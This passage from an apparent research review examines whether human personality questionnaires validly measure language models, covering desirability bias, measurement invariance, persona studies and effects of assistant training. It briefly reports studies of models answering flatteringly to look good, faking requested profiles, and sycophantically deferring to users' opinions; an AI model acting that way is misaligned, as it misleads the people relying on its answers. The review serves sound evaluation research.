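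signal = (u_right − u_left) / √2

A higher signal makes answers near the right-hand end more likely. In principle, fitting all the answers together puts the respondents on a common scale.

The desirability matching makes this difficult in practice. If neuroticism is recast as emotional stability, the two statements in each of the 30 pairs either both describe the admired end of a trait or both describe the opposite end. If a respondent's level rises by an amount c on all five admired traits, the signal changes in proportion to c(a_right − a_left), which is zero when the two statements reflect their traits equally strongly. A general rise toward the admired end therefore hardly changes the answers, whether it comes from faking or from a better character, and a model that really was better than most people on every trait would score little higher than they do. Faking on the rating scales was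 a rise of this kind, so some of the drop from 45 significant effects to 4 follows from the design of the pairs.

#### What the format costs

Because the personas had known trait levels, Okada and colleagues could check how well each format recovered them. The estimated and intended levels usually correlated more strongly for rating scales. With forced choice, most correlations were still at least .50, which the researchers treat as acceptable. The weaker correlations may be partly due to having fewer answers, since 60 statements give 60 ratings but only 30 comparisons. The researchers recommend rating scales for recovering a persona under honest instructions, and matched pairs when a model may be trying to look good.

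Neither recommendation gives a human percentile for the forced-choice scores. That would require people to answer the same 30 pairs, which Okada and colleagues leave to future research.

Li, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding LLM Personality Measurement*, asked six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to rank statements in blocks of three by how well each described the model's "nature as an AI". The models still scored higher on conscientiousness and agreeableness than on extraversion and neuroticism. This suggests that the familiar profile doesn't come only from agreeing with every attractive statement. But statements in the same block could differ by up to two points on a ten-point desirability scale, so a model could often still pick the most flattering one. Because the scoring simply used ranks, the results show each model's relative strengths but not where it would fall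 among people.

Methods that reduce this bias in people may not work on models. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (Weeber, Hinz and colleagues, 2026) compared people with eleven models on four surveys that describe imaginary people, such as job applicants, and vary details like gender and nationality at random. Human respondents tend to reveal more prejudice this way than when asked directly, because the purpose of the study is less obvious. Models with assistant training often favored the groups that people rated lower, although some of the same models showed negative bias on less explicit tasks. Mentioning a person's religion or gender apparently prompted the approved judgment even though nobody had asked about prejudice.

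### When the approved answer is true

Some psychologists object that correcting for desirable answers removes accurate information. McCrae and Costa (1983), in *Social desirability scales*, tested this with 215 adults, whose spouses also rated their personalities. If desirability scales measure distortion, correcting people's self-descriptions for it should have brought them closer to their spouses' ratings, but in most cases it moved them further away.

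For neuroticism, the correlation between self-ratings and spouse ratings fell from .58 to .49 after the correction. People with high desirability scores rated themselves as less neurotic (a correlation of −.49), and their spouses also saw them as less neurotic. If the spouses' ratings had been unrelated to the desirability scores, the correction would have raised the correlation to about .67. McCrae and Costa concluded that the desirability scales measured "substance", or real differences in personality, more than "style".

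Vésteinsdóttir and colleagues disagree, because a spouse can be biased too. They had 70 couples complete the same kind of ratings and gave both partners the Marlowe-Crowne scale. Spouses who answered more desirably about themselves also rated their partners as more agreeable, more conscientious and less neurotic, with correlations of .24, .33 and −.27. If a husband and wife both prefer flattering answers, their ratings will agree partly for that reason. Correcting for that preference will then lower their agreement, even if the correction is sound. The sample was small, but it shows that the 1983 result has another explanation. They also point out that McCrae and Costa's volunteers answered anonymously and had nothing to gain, so the 1983 result doesn't apply to job applicants.

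*Substance and style in socially desirable responding* suggests that desirability scores reflect both the situation and something lasting about the person. Army officer trainees generally got higher scores as applicants than they did three years later, but those who scored high the first time tended to score high again.

The substance argument partly applies to language models, because an assistant that agrees it is polite, or denies that it insults people, may be describing its replies accurately. Subtracting a standard amount for flattery would then make its percentile less accurate. O'Malley's results are another reason to avoid a fixed correction, since the size and even the direction of the shift depended on the model and the questionnaire.

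GPT-4 was the same model whether a prompt contained 1 item or 20, so the 0.77 difference between its agreeableness scores can't reflect two different lasting levels of the trait. At least one of the scores must be wrong as a description of the model in general, and the experiment doesn't show which.

Researchers would need an outside observer to decide, as McCrae and Costa did, and the objection to spouses as observers applies even more strongly to models. Researchers often have one language model judge another's replies, but GPT-5's and Gemini 2.5 Pro's desirability ratings correlated at .99 in Okada's study, so a judge model is likely to share the test-taker's idea of a good answer. Human raters are more independent. In Contreras's study of 25 models, their ratings had almost no correlation with the models' self-descriptions, so the substance argument has little support as an explanation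 of how models differ. Assistants as a group may still be as considerate as they claim, because the correlation across models would be close to zero even if all of them were equally kind.

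## Whether the items measure the same trait in models and people

A model could answer every item candidly, with no bias toward agreeing, and still get a misleading percentile. Comparing its score with human norms requires that an answer of 4 reflect the same level of the trait whoever gives it. Psychologists call this measurement invariance. They check for it before comparing groups of people, such as those who took a questionnaire in different languages, and it matters at least as much when comparing models with people.

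### Three levels of invariance

The usual starting point is an equation for the answer to a single item:

answer = α + λθ + ε

Here θ is the respondent's trait level, now measured in standard deviations from the human average. The intercept α is the typical answer of a respondent whose trait level is zero. The loading λ is how many steps the answer rises for each standard deviation of the trait, and ε covers everything else that affects the answer.

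Sühr and colleagues use a definition that the psychometrician William Meredith published in 1993. A set of answers X is invariant for a group g if

F(X | θ, g) = F(X | θ)

where F is the distribution of answers. Once a researcher knows a respondent's trait level, knowing the group adds nothing to a prediction of the answers. Full invariance is rare, so researchers usually test for it in steps, each of which includes the one before:

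- Same pattern: the same items belong to the same traits in both groups.
- Same loadings (metric invariance): each item also responds equally strongly to its trait.
- Same intercepts (scalar invariance): respondents with the same trait level also give the same answers on average.

A hypothetical example shows how much each step matters for a percentile. Suppose people average 3.5 on an agreeableness scale (the intercept), with a standard deviation of 0.7, and each standard deviation of the trait adds 0.6 to the score (the loading). Model A has the same loading as people but an intercept of 3.8. Model B has the same intercept as people but a loading of 0.2.

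| Trait level | Person | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2.9 (20th) | 3.2 (33rd) | 3.3 (39th) |
| 0 | 3.5 (50th) | 3.8 (67th) | 3.5 (50th) |
| +1 | 4.1 (80th) | 4.4 (90th) | 3.7 (61st) |

The percentiles in each row should be equal, because all three respondents have the same trait level, but Model A's is too high in every row. Its scores still rise by 0.6 per standard deviation of the trait, so a researcher could compare two versions of it and interpret the gap like one between two people. Equal loadings are enough for that comparison. Ranking a model among people also requires equal intercepts, the strictest of the three levels.

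This last condition fails if agreement bias or socially desirable responding is stronger in a model than in people, because either one shifts the model's answers without any change in the trait.

To test for invariance, researchers specify which items belong to which trait, estimate the loadings and intercepts in each group, and check whether forcing these to be equal across groups makes the equations fit the answers clearly worse. The test requires many respondents in each group who differ in the trait. A single model has at most one level of the trait, so researchers have formed groups from repeated runs of one model, from one model playing many characters, or from many different models. These three kinds of group support different conclusions.

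### Looking for the human factors

In *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, Sühr and colleagues looked for the Big Five in BFI-2 answers from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2. They collected 100 completed questionnaires from each model in each of three settings:

- The prompt contained a persona, a few lines about an imaginary person who might be a vegan with a marketing job, and the model saw one item at a time.
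- The prompt contained a persona, and the model also saw all the earlier items with its own answers.
- The prompt contained no persona, but the researchers fixed the answer to the first item.

They then looked for groups of items whose answers rose and fell together. In people, the BFI-2 gives five clear groups, one for each trait, with forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items pointing in opposite directions. No model produced this pattern in any setting. GPT-4 separated forward-keyed from reverse-keyed items to a limited extent. Llama 2's answers formed two groups instead of five when it was used without personas.

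The team also measured how well the human structure fits each set of answers. The comparative fit index (CFI) is 1 when a proposed structure reproduces the correlations between items perfectly, and psychologists usually want at least .95. The table gives the results for personas with earlier answers in view. The one-factor and three-facet figures are averages over the five traits.

| Respondents | One factor per trait | Three facets per trait | All five traits together |
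|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | .49 | .61 | .32 |
| GPT-3.5 | .74 | .39 | .36 |
| GPT-4 | .78 | .55 | .58 |
| People | .79 | .90 | .71 |

Neither the models nor the people reach .95 here, so a model's failure to reach it is weak evidence by itself. Contreras likewise found poor fit for a questionnaire designed for language models and describes this as typical of broad personality factors. In the one-factor column, GPT-4 matches people. The facet column is more informative, because splitting each trait into the BFI-2's three facets makes the structure fit people's answers much better and GPT-4's worse. When the researchers added a factor for acquiescence, the fit became acceptable or nearly so for people, but the software could not find a solution for any of the models.

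Because the models' answers did not fit the expected factor pattern, Sühr and colleagues could not formally compare loadings and intercepts. Their samples were also small for a 60-item questionnaire, and the human figure for all five traits comes from the IPIP markers, not the BFI-2.

Peereboom and colleagues had larger samples and used no personas. They analyzed HEXACO-60 answers from their 365 British adults, along with 399 sets of answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo and 387 from GPT-4, generated at temperatures between 0 and 1. The six-trait structure fitted the adults only moderately well, with a CFI of .75. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the analysis produced correlations between traits larger than 1, which is impossible, and for GPT-4 it did not converge on a solution. They had to leave out GPT-4 Turbo because it answered some items identically every time.

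Peereboom and colleagues then looked for factors in the answers without specifying them in advance. The adults' answers formed seven factors, most of which resembled the HEXACO traits. In both GPT models, the largest factor consisted almost entirely of reverse-keyed items, so the wording of an item mattered more than the trait it belonged to. GPT-4 did have two small factors made up only of honesty-humility or emotionality items. To check whether mixing temperatures had distorted the results, the team collected 401 more answer sheets from each model at each of ten fixed temperatures, but found no sensible structure at any of them.

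They also show how ordinary scale scores can hide this problem. They gave the same respondents a questionnaire about dark traits, such as cruelty and entitlement, which should be the opposite of honesty-humility. The correlations between honesty-humility and the four dark traits ranged from −.33 to −.57 among people and from −.22 to −.24 across GPT-4's runs. A researcher who looked only at these correlations might have concluded that the questionnaires worked for GPT-4, though less well than for people. For GPT-3.5 Turbo the correlations were about +.4, so runs that described a more honest character also tended to describe a crueler one.

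### What repeated runs can show

Repeated runs of one model are more like one person retaking a test than different people taking it. The HEXACO traits describe how people differ, so we have no reason to expect the variation between runs to reflect them, even if the model has a definite level of each trait.

The same problem affects an example in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests*, a position paper by Sühr and colleagues. For the BFI-2 item "Is inventive, finds clever ways to do things", they compare a loading on openness of .60 among 470 people with one of .25 across 100 runs of GPT-4. Squaring the loadings gives the share of the variation in answers that openness explains, 36 percent for people and about 6 percent for GPT-4. But if openness were a stable trait of GPT-4, it would hardly vary from run to run, so we would expect a low loading whether or not GPT-4 has the trait. GPT-4 also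 gave the same answer to 18 of the 60 items in every run, so the analysis had to leave those items out. Sühr and colleagues concede that treating a model as a population is disputable.

Peereboom and colleagues make a similar concession, but add that even if a model is like an individual, honesty-humility and the dark traits should correlate as they do among people. That is doubtful, because a correlation across people need not hold within one person. For example, people who exercise more tend to have lower resting heart rates, yet any one person's heart rate is highest during exercise.

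The run-based studies are therefore strong evidence against treating a model as a group of humanlike respondents, but they provide much less evidence about a model that is a single respondent with fixed traits.

### The strongest case for valid scores

*Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues, 2023; journal version in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2025) makes the most thorough case that questionnaires can measure something real in models. The researchers tested 18 models from the PaLM, Llama 2, Mistral and GPT families, six of them base models and twelve trained to follow instructions.

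To vary each model's answers, the researchers wrote the prompts around 50 short biographies. One describes someone who likes mushroom ravioli, has never met their father and works in an animal shelter. They combined each biography with five ways of introducing an item and five ways of presenting the answer options, giving 50 × 5 × 5 = 1,250 simulated respondents per model. Each simulated respondent answered the 300-item IPIP-NEO, the 44-item BFI and 11 scales for related characteristics such as aggression and creativity. The researchers sent every item as a separate request.

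The researchers asked four things of the scores:

- Reliability: the items of a scale should hang together, with Cronbach's alpha and two similar measures all at .70 or higher.
- Convergent validity: a trait's scores on the IPIP-NEO and the BFI should correlate at .60 or higher.
- Discriminant validity: that correlation should exceed the trait's correlations with other traits by at least .40 on average.
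- Criterion validity: the scores should correlate with the 11 related scales at least as strongly as they do in people.

The table shows the first three for seven of the models, averaged over traits except for alpha.

| Model | Alpha on the IPIP-NEO | Convergent correlation | Margin over other traits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B (base) | −.63 to .07 | .00 | −.02 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | .29 to .53 | .28 | .09 |
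| Llama 2-Chat 70B | .81 to .93 | .80 | .42 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | .88 to .95 | .84 | .28 |
| GPT-4o mini | .90 to .95 | .81 | .43 |
| GPT-4o | .95 to .97 | .90 | .48 |
| Flan-PaLM 540B | .95 to .98 | .90 | .51 |

All six base models failed. Among the others, larger models generally did better, and GPT-4o and Flan-PaLM 540B received the best overall ratings. GPT-3.5 Turbo's scores had excellent reliability but didn't separate the traits well enough. Llama 2-Chat 70B and GPT-4o mini were borderline, since the preprint also gives them margins of .39 and .38, just under the threshold.

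Criterion validity was also good. In the larger models, simulated respondents with high agreeableness scored low on aggression, and those with high neuroticism reported more negative emotion, as in people. For Flan-PaLM 540B, conscientiousness correlated at .74 with valuing achievement and .73 with valuing conformity.

All of these scales are questionnaires, so they might agree only because the models fill in forms in a consistent way. Serapio-García and colleagues therefore added a writing task. They had four models write social media posts as characters with different personalities. Adjectives set each character's traits at one of nine levels, such as from "extremely" unfriendly to "extremely" friendly. Software that estimates personality from text then rated the posts. Its ratings correlated with the characters' questionnaire scores at .67 on average, compared with .38 in earlier research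 on people.

The team argued against using factor analysis as a main test, because repeating 50 biographies with small changes in wording doesn't produce the random individual variation the method needs. They still ran an exploratory factor analysis, "with great caution". More than 72 percent of the IPIP-NEO items grouped with the expected trait in GPT-4o and Flan-PaLM 540B, compared with less than 45 percent in Llama 2-Chat 7B and Mixtral 8x7B Instruct. Even in the best models, some factors correlated only weakly with the ordinary scores for their traits, at .41 for extraversion in GPT-4o and .38 for neuroticism in Flan-PaLM 540B.

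These results suggest that Sühr and colleagues' findings partly reflect a limitation of older or smaller models. A capable model that plays many characters can reproduce much of the human pattern.

### From the characters to the model itself

None of the four tests can detect a difference in intercepts, because all of them use correlations and variances, which don't change when a constant is added to every score:

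corr(X + c, Y) = corr(X, Y)

If a model described every character half an answer step too favorably on agreeableness, the percentile would change, but alpha, the convergent correlation and the correlation with aggression would stay the same (as long as no answers hit the end of the scale). A model could therefore pass every test that Serapio-García and colleagues set and still have a meaningless rank among people.

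It is also unclear whose personality the scores describe. An actor who plays 50 roles convincingly must know how traits go together in people, for instance that irritable people tend to be less forgiving. The actor's performances would pass the same tests, but an audience would learn little from them about the actor's own temper. The writing task has the same limitation, because the adjectives in the prompt shaped both the questionnaire answers and the posts. The correlation of .67 therefore shows that a model plays a described character consistently across two tasks. Most of the percentiles in earlier sections, however, are for models given no character description.

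The best argument for extending the persona results to an ordinary chatbot is probably that the helpful assistant is itself a role the model learned in training, so items that work for 50 roles may well work for one more. But the 50 biographies describe people, who have parents, pets and favorite foods. The assistant usually describes itself as an AI, and items about parties or untidy rooms may work quite differently for it.

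Good reliability with personas doesn't guarantee useful scores either. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) reports BFI alphas averaging .79 to .86 for models playing characters, about the same as in people. But those scores correlated only .06 to .07 with the models' behavior in the study's tasks. The study attributes this to a mismatch between the Big Five and the tasks, and the tasks were very different from writing posts in character.

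Newer models still don't fully reproduce the human structure when they simulate survey respondents. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) finds that their answers to items on the same scale correlate too strongly, with a median alpha of .88 against .81 in the human data. It also compares factor structures using an index where 1 means identical and .85 is the usual minimum for fair similarity. The typical generative model scored .82, while a group of 100 real people scored .97.

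The result depends on the questionnaire. The earlier audit, *Plausible but Not Valid*, found that models preserved the structure of questions about work performance. For questions about engagement, ten of the 37 models did no better than chance, including one with a similarity of .856, which would normally count as a pass. For a few of these ten, the factor analysis failed to reach a solution.

### What an item about parties means to a model

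An IPIP item for extraversion reads "Love large parties". A person who disagrees is usually expressing a preference, since they could go to parties and would rather not. A chatbot can't attend one, and there are several ways it could arrive at an answer:

- It answers literally and disagrees, because it has never been to a party.
- It takes the item as a metaphor for enjoying conversation with many people, and agrees.
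- It answers as a typical person or a friendly character would.
- It picks the neutral option because the item doesn't apply.

Each of these gives a number from 1 to 5, and the usual scoring treats them all as degrees of sociability. If the model answers literally, the item has a very low intercept and a loading of zero, because the answer would be the same however warmly the model talked.

Literal answers can also raise a score. *LLMs Aren't Human* (Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues, 2026) gives "I leave my belongings around" as an item that cannot apply to a language model. A model that strongly disagrees is answering truthfully, because it has no belongings, but the answer is scored 5, the highest mark for tidiness. Suppose a model scores 5 on two such items in a 12-item conscientiousness scale and averages 3.4 on the other ten after recoding. Its overall score is 3.67, which is at the 62nd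 percentile of the BFI-2 norms. The other ten items alone would put it at the 48th.

Content validity is how well a test's items suit and cover what the test is supposed to measure. Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026) assessed it for five Big Five inventories as descriptions of language models in *Personality Without Persons?*. Inventories with items adapted to models could reach a sufficient standard, but the original human ones did not. *The Artificial Personality Model* (Dregger, Petz and colleagues, 2026) reports that the BFI and the 120-item IPIP-NEO were among those that fell short, while the BFI-LLM and the LMLPA, both written for language models, did well.

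If researchers rewrite the items for models, they can't use the existing norms to compute percentiles, because the people in the norm samples answered the original items. Researchers could give the adapted items to people, but an item about how a chatbot handles a user's request may make as little sense to a person as the party item does to a chatbot. Psychologists sometimes link two versions of a test through a few items that both groups can answer, such as "Respect others". This works only if the shared items have the same loadings and intercepts in both groups, which is itself in doubt.

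Better items also didn't separate the five traits. Zierahn and colleagues gave the best-performing inventory to 244 models from 49 families. Differences between models accounted for only 3 percent of the variation in scores, and four of the five traits were almost indistinguishable, with correlations of at least .92. This is stronger evidence than the run-based studies provide, because the respondents were different models. It suggests that high ranks on conscientiousness and agreeableness may be largely the same finding.

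The 3 percent figure has a more limited meaning. Models could all be alike and still differ from people. A hundred basketball players who were all exactly two metres tall would be taller than nearly every other adult. But a researcher could not use them to check whether answers to a new height questionnaire vary with height, because their heights do not vary. Similarity among models likewise makes it harder to establish that an item tracks a trait in them.

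A questionnaire that works well for people may describe a chatbot poorly even when people rate it instead of the model rating itself. Dregger and colleagues ran three experiments with 395 participants on how people perceive the personalities of conversational agents. Agreeableness and conscientiousness partly carried over from human personality, but extraversion did not form a separate dimension. In one experiment, the BFI-2 had poor reliability and its factors made no sense.

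### Is the comparison an "ontological error"?

The position paper by Sühr and colleagues goes further than asking for more validation. It calls reading a model's score on a human test as a human trait an "ontological error", a mistake about what kind of thing the score describes. The argument has three steps:

1. A psychological test is more than a list of questions. Its scores have meaning because researchers chose the items, and estimated how they relate to traits, using a defined group of people.
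2. A language model does not belong to that group. The loadings may differ, and the traits themselves may not apply, because psychologists derived them from the behavior of people with bodies and social lives.
3. Until researchers show that the items work in the same way for models, a model's score is not a measurement of the human trait.

The first step is standard psychometrics. The second is hard to dispute if it is limited to the claim that the loadings and traits *may* differ. Together they support the rule that nobody should interpret a model's percentile as a trait level without first checking whether the items measure the same trait in models and people. Psychologists already apply this rule when they use a questionnaire in a new country.

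The word "ontological" is too strong for this argument, because a lack of validation leaves open whether the trait exists. Sühr and colleagues themselves say that nobody can prove that models lack personality. Their comparison with a heart rate monitor on a robot arm is persuasive because everyone already knows that the arm has no heart, but whether language models have personality is still in question. A closer comparison might be a bathroom scale on the Moon, which responds to something real but gives the wrong number until someone recalibrates it.

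Nor is it enough to point out that a language model only predicts the next token. That describes how the model produces its answers. It doesn't settle whether the model has a lasting tendency to be patient or considerate, just as a description of neurons firing doesn't settle it for a person. Zierahn and colleagues' *LLMs Aren’t Human* uses a better test, with six features that define personality traits in people:

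- They are internal to the person.
- They are fairly stable over time.
- They are consistent across situations.
- They distinguish people from one another.
- They influence behavior.
- They summarize behavior in suitable words.

The paper concludes that models fully meet none of these, but it describes the evidence on several as mixed or insufficient, which is reason to doubt that models have those features but doesn't show that they lack them. On stability, for instance, Shao and colleagues later managed to recognize models from their answers, which is some evidence that models are stable.

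Serapio-García and colleagues are the hardest case for the position paper because they did try to validate the tests on models, a step it criticizes researchers for skipping. They argue that the factor structure need not match the human one as long as the scores are reliable and relate to other measures as expected. That is reasonable for checking whether a model can play an agreeable character, but it isn't enough for ranking a model among people, because the ranking depends on the intercepts.

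Peereboom and colleagues make the more basic objection that even checking whether a test measures its intended trait in a model presupposes that the model has the trait. They cite *AI Psychometrics*, an article by Max Pellert and co-authors, as work that recognizes the need for such a check. But assuming that a trait exists and then looking for signs that it doesn't is an ordinary way to test the assumption, and Peereboom and colleagues do this in their own factor analysis.

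### How researchers could test the intercepts

Some checks don't require a population of models. Psychologists can take a single answer sheet and check how common its pattern of answers is among people with the same trait score. Sühr and colleagues used a similar approach to examine agree bias. The same method could show whether a model with GPT-5's conscientiousness score rates tidiness items much higher, relative to the other items, than people with that score do. If it does, those items probably relate to conscientiousness differently in the model than in people.

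This method would miss a model that answers every item on the scale a little too favorably, since its answers would look like those of a more conscientious person. To detect this, researchers would need evidence from outside the questionnaire. They could have raters read replies from people and models to the same requests, without knowing which were which, and then match people and models whose replies seemed equally considerate. If the matched models still scored higher on agreeableness, for example by 0.3 of a step, that gap would be a rough estimate of the difference in intercepts. The estimate would be only as good as the match, which is limited because considerate replies to strangers are a small part of agreeableness in people.

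## Whether assistant training changes conduct or only self-description

An assistant model may strongly agree that it is considerate and kind because training made it so, in which case its answer and a high agreeableness score are both roughly accurate. Or training may have taught the model only how an assistant talks about itself, without improving how it treats users. The same question applies to conscientiousness, since a model may have learned to check its work or only to say that it does.

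A questionnaire can't show whether training changed a model's conduct or only its self-description, because both could produce the same answers. Researchers have to compare the answers with what the model does when someone asks it for advice, a letter or a decision. The result may also differ by trait. Training could change how a model treats users, for example, without making it any more careful.

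### Training moves the answers

The base models BERT and GPT-2 ranked closer to the human median than many assistants do now, but they were also much smaller and older. A fairer test compares models of the same period, ideally the same model before and after assistant training.

Lee, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Have Distinct and Consistent Personality?*, gave nine models a test called TRAIT, which has 8,000 multiple-choice questions. They used GPT-4 to turn 71 items from the BFI and a questionnaire about dark traits into everyday dilemmas. In one, a user who walks to clear their mind finds that inviting friends makes the walks less peaceful, and asks what to do. Two of the four options suit an extravert, such as keeping the walks social, and two suit an introvert, such as walking alone. Scores run from 0 to 100 and rise with the probability the model assigns to the high-trait options.

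The table shows the averages for four base models and five assistants, followed by the two models that Lee and colleagues tested before and after assistant training.

| Trait | Base models | Assistants | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | 66.7 | 78.3 | 74 → 72 | 71 → 77 |
| Conscientiousness | 81.7 | 91.0 | 86 → 88 | 86 → 89 |
| Extraversion | 46.9 | 32.8 | 41 → 32 | 48 → 35 |
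| Openness | 67.8 | 56.3 | 71 → 49 | 75 → 58 |

The averages probably exaggerate how much training raises agreeableness and conscientiousness. The assistant group includes GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet, but the base group doesn't include their base versions. In the two before-and-after pairs, conscientiousness rose by only 2 or 3 points, and Mistral's agreeableness fell slightly. The drops in extraversion and openness were larger and appeared in both pairs.

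Training had a much bigger effect on Llama 2 7B, which Lee and colleagues followed through two stages. Fine-tuning on example conversations raised its agreeableness score by 22.9 points and its conscientiousness score by 10.4. Preference tuning, in which a model learns from pairs of replies with one marked as better, then changed none of the Big Five scores by more than 2.7 points.

Lee and colleagues then used a classifier to label the training examples as high or low in each trait. For seven of the eight traits in TRAIT, the scores moved in the direction the fine-tuning examples leaned. The preference data were almost evenly balanced between high and low examples. The content of the examples may therefore matter more than the training method, although the classifier was trained on TRAIT questions.

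TRAIT questions come closer to measuring conduct than self-ratings do, because the model chooses what a user should do. But the model only picks from given answers, and the scores compare models with one another, so they don't translate into human percentiles.

In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) gave the BFI to six small base models and the assistant version of each. The assistants scored higher than the base models on openness and agreeableness and lower on neuroticism, but did not differ significantly on conscientiousness or extraversion.

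The paper's figure for agreeableness, 0.74, is a coefficient from a logistic regression that predicts whether an answer sheet came from an assistant. With the other traits held constant, one more standard deviation of agreeableness multiplies the odds that the sheet came from an assistant by about 2.1 (e^0.74). The paper misreads this coefficient as a difference of about half a standard deviation. It doesn't give the gap between the two groups' means, so readers can't convert it into a change in percentile.

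After assistant training, openness scores rose on the BFI but fell on TRAIT, and conscientiousness scores rose clearly only on TRAIT. Training changes the answers, but the direction and size of the change depend on the test and the model.

### Three early GPT models and 320,128 people

*RealBehavior* (2023) was one of the first papers to compare successive models with a large human sample. It compared three early OpenAI models' scores on the 120-item IPIP-NEO with the averages Johnson had published for 320,128 people.

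| Trait | text-davinci-001 | text-davinci-002 | text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | 2.66 | 2.89 | 4.20 |
| Conscientiousness | 2.95 | 3.25 | 4.67 |
| Extraversion | 3.49 | 3.55 | 3.57 |
| Openness | 3.23 | 3.37 | 3.89 |

The update from text-davinci-002 to text-davinci-003 moved the model's scores from below the human averages to above them. The study attributes the jump to reinforcement learning from human feedback, which OpenAI added for text-davinci-003. In this step, people compare replies and training makes the preferred kind more likely. Lee and colleagues found that preference tuning had almost no effect, but they studied a different tuning method and different data.

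Part of the jump came from a change in how the models used the answer scale. The two older models mostly gave neutral answers, whereas text-davinci-003 began to choose the ends of the scale. Training may have made the model more likely to describe itself in definite terms without changing how it behaves.

*RealBehavior* also includes a "behavior test", in which models described what they would do in everyday situations, such as a job interview, and a classifier rated which traits the descriptions suggested. These ratings correlated with the questionnaire scores at .61 to .65 for agreeableness and .77 to .79 for conscientiousness. But a model's account of what it would do is another self-description, so a model that had learned only how to talk about itself would produce the same match. The correlations also come from only three models, each run at five temperatures.

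### Training also changes choices in experiments

Some evidence suggests that training reaches beyond self-description. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, assembled transcripts of psychology experiments with 208,021 participants and almost 26 million responses. They measured how well base models and their trained versions predicted each response, using the negative log-likelihood:

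NLL = −ln(p)

Here p is the probability the model gave to the person's actual response. The NLL is 0.69 when p is 50 percent and 1.39 when p is 25 percent, so lower values mean better predictions.

The base model predicted people better than its trained version in almost every comparison, across three families of open models. The average difference was small, at 0.11 standard deviations for models trained to follow instructions and 0.14 for reasoning models. But in the Qwen family, the gap for instruction-following models grew from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5.

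Reduced randomness alone does not seem to explain why training makes models worse at predicting human responses. A model that nearly always gives the same answer will predict varied human responses poorly, even if that answer is the most common one among people. But if training only made models less random, their most likely answer should match people's responses at least as often as before, and Binz and colleagues found that it matched less often.

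These results are good evidence that training changes more than how a model describes itself, but they don't show that it makes a model kinder. The largest gaps were in reasoning and language experiments, where people make characteristic mistakes that training may remove. The experiments also measure a model's predictions of other people's responses, which may differ from what it does when it answers a user as an assistant.

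The same training that often raises a model's agreeableness score also makes its responses in experiments less like people's. This weakens the case for assuming that a model's agreeableness percentile predicts the behavior it would predict in a person.

### Items that models already know

Models can also learn approved answers from published questionnaires, because the items, scoring keys and many descriptions of high scorers are public. Han, Song and colleagues (2025) tested 21 models' knowledge of four questionnaires, including the BFI, in *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs*. The table gives results averaged over the four questionnaires and, where there is one, the result of random guessing on the BFI.

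| Task | GPT-5 | Average model | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplying an item's missing keyword | 79% | 39% | – |
| Naming the trait an item measures (1 is perfect) | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.20 |
| Error in scoring the answer options | 0.01 | 0.44 | 1.60 |
| Error in hitting a requested score | 0.10 | 0.45 | 1.73 |

The keyword task is the best evidence of memory, because many words would fit a sentence such as "I see myself as someone who is…". Naming the trait requires no memory of the item, since anyone who knows what extraversion means can tell that an item about being talkative belongs to it. When the researchers gave models only a questionnaire's name and an item number, the average model's attempt was no closer to the real item than a short definition of the trait was. GPT-5's attempts were clearly closer.

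The last row shows that GPT-5 could produce almost any BFI profile on request. As with instructions to make a good impression, this shows what the model can do when asked, not what it usually does. Han, Song and colleagues did not test whether familiar items lead to higher scores.

Models can also describe themselves coherently when the questionnaire items are unfamiliar. Contreras wrote 300 new items about habits specific to language models, and the 25 models answered them consistently. One group of items, drawn from 11 of the 12 habits the questionnaire was meant to cover, amounted to a general description of a good assistant.

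### Self-descriptions and conduct within one model

To find out whether the answers predict conduct, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues gave 12 assistant models the BFI, a self-regulation questionnaire and several tasks adapted from psychology:

- In a card game, the model chose how many of 32 cards to turn over, knowing that some would cost it points.
- In a test of stereotyping, it matched names from different social groups with positive or negative words.
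- In a test of honesty, it answered factual questions, stated its confidence, and later stated it again.
- In a test of sycophancy, it answered a moral dilemma, then saw the dilemma again with a user's opposing opinion.

Research on people predicts the direction of many links between these traits and tasks. Agreeable people, for example, should defer more often to others' opinions. The researchers counted how often the links in models had the expected direction. Chance alone would give 50 percent. The rate ranged from 45 percent for neuroticism to 62 percent for agreeableness, and chance could explain the result for every trait.

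Larger models did somewhat better than smaller Llama and Qwen models, which scored between 43 and 50 percent. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached 64 percent, GPT-4o 68 percent and Qwen3 235B 82 percent, although only Qwen3 235B was clearly above chance.

These percentages are weaker evidence than they look, because the researchers estimated the links between self-ratings and conduct separately for each model. They tested whether a model conforms more under settings where it rates itself as more agreeable, but the settings differed only in the general system prompt, the temperature and the random seed. A fixed trait would hardly vary across such runs, so we would expect no link to conduct even if the model's average score were accurate. Analyses that pooled several models also found few consistent links, but the similarity among assistants can make links harder to detect.

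The same team also tried to change self-description and conduct directly by telling models to be agreeable, using three styles of prompt. Self-rated agreeableness rose sharply with all three, but the models' tendency to give way to a user's opinion changed little and inconsistently. A similar instruction to show self-control raised self-rated self-regulation but did not reliably change how the models played the card game.

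Here, self-description clearly changed without the expected change in conduct. But the change came from a prompt, and training could work differently. Giving way on a moral question is also a narrow sign of agreeableness, and a considerate adviser might well refuse. In other studies, conduct did follow the prompt. Serapio-García and colleagues' characters wrote posts that matched their questionnaire scores, and Sakai and colleagues' models cooperated more when shown their BFI scores.

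### Low prejudice scores and unequal treatment

*Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* examines sexism and racism, where the approved answer is especially obvious. The researchers gave 17 models questionnaires on both, then had them write reference letters for men and women and recommend neighborhoods to Black and white users. They counted stereotyped wording in the letters as evidence of sexism, and recommending better-off neighborhoods to white users as evidence of racism.

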